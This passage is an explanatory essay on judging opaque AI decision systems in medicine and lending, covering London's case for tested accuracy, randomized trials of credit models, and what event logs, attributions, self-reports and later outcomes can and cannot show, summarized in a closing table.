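Alex John London, a philosopher at Carnegie Mellon University, argues in *Artificial Intelligence and Black-Box Medical Decisions* (2019) that tested accuracy can be enough. Doctors prescribed aspirin for decades before anyone knew how it worked, and they still don't fully understand how lithium treats bipolar disorder. Medicine also has a long history of convincing theories that led to harmful treatments. London therefore prefers good evidence that a system is accurate and reliable for a specific use to an explanation of how it works.

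An ordinary accuracy test would probably have approved the pneumonia model, but it would have measured how well the model predicted deaths under existing care, and the hospitals wanted to use the model to change that care. London's requirement that the evidence match the specific use would rule out relying on such a test, so the model is not a clear counterexample to his view. His drug examples also set a demanding standard, since drug trials usually assign treatments at random. An equivalent trial of the unedited pneumonia model would have sent some asthma patients home. Someone reading the model who knew that these patients had received intensive care could find the fault without putting anyone at risk.

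A lender can run such a trial more safely by approving a random selection of applicants who scored between 50 and 59 and seeing how many repay. This would cost some money, but it would produce evidence about people the lender would normally refuse, which ordinary loan records lack. Few lenders could answer every question this way, though, and a rented model, unlike a drug, might change before the trial ended.

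Accuracy also doesn't show whether a criterion is acceptable. American lenders must give refused applicants specific reasons however accurate their models are, and a model that predicted defaults perfectly by using ethnic group would still be illegal. London's position is strongest where people need only a correct answer, such as whether a scan shows a tumour, and where someone later finds out whether the answer was correct.

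### What an incomplete record is good for

People can't read the workings of the lender's language model, and it is unlikely to get a full trial, so for now they have to rely on its incomplete records. Those records can still be useful for narrower purposes than validating the whole method. An applicant who sees "missed payment" among the reasons can produce a receipt. One who learns that the system left out their letter can ask for a re-run that includes it. The lender can check both objections, and neither applicant has to understand the model.

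Records also let a lender detect changes in a model's behavior. The lender could keep 500 old applications and rerun them whenever the supplier updates the model. If rerunning the same version usually changes 12 decisions because of random variation, and an update changes 40, the lender has good reason to delay the update until someone has reviewed the changed cases. It can also compare average attributions, provided it keeps the method and baseline fixed. This may reveal a shift even if the method's estimates of each input's contribution are questionable. These comparisons don't show whether the old version was better than the new one.

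If a lender discovers a fault, it uses the log to find the people the fault harmed. Legal 500 reports that the OCC's framework suggests a bank may respond to an AI error by identifying everyone affected and assessing the harm to each. That requires only a reliable record of which version handled which application. Without one, the lender might know that version 4.2 misread employers' letters but not know whose loans to reconsider.

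An incomplete record can reassure people who ought to be worried, and the experiments on readers lend some support to this concern. A lender can reduce the danger by checking every explanation and by withholding self-reports from loan officers unless tests show that they help. But some faults would go undetected even if the lender used the record in all of these ways. If every version of the model had learned the asthma pattern, the attributions would stay stable and the re-runs would agree, but the mistaken decisions would continue.

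The table lists each kind of record alongside the questions a validator asks. It includes later outcomes, such as repayments or deaths, because none of the other records contain them.

| Record | Did the system run as recorded? | What influenced an output? | Is the method sound for its purpose? | Has something changed? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Event log | Yes, if an outsider holds copies of the hashes and every event reached the log | Only by ruling out what never reached the model, or through re-runs | No | Yes, for logged versions, settings, inputs and outputs |
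| Readable weights | No; a log has to show that this model ran | Yes, once someone chooses a comparison | Partly; an expert may spot a weight that makes no sense | Yes, by comparing versions |
| Computed attribution | No | Partly; the answer depends on the method and baseline | Rarely; it may suggest what to test | Yes, with the method and baseline fixed |
| Record of grouping | Partly; a re-run can reproduce the groups | Partly; it shows which items the system counted together | No; people have to judge whether the groups suit the purpose | Yes, when items move between groups |
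| Self-report | No | Unreliably; it can suggest an input to remove and test | No | Poorly; the report and the behaviour can change separately |
| Written explanation or reasoning trace | No | Partly; it helps predict other decisions but may omit an influence | Partly; an expert can test a stated principle on other cases | Poorly, for the same reason |
| Later outcomes | No | No | Partly; they show whether predictions came true under the conditions at the time | Yes, but only after the loans or treatments have run their course |
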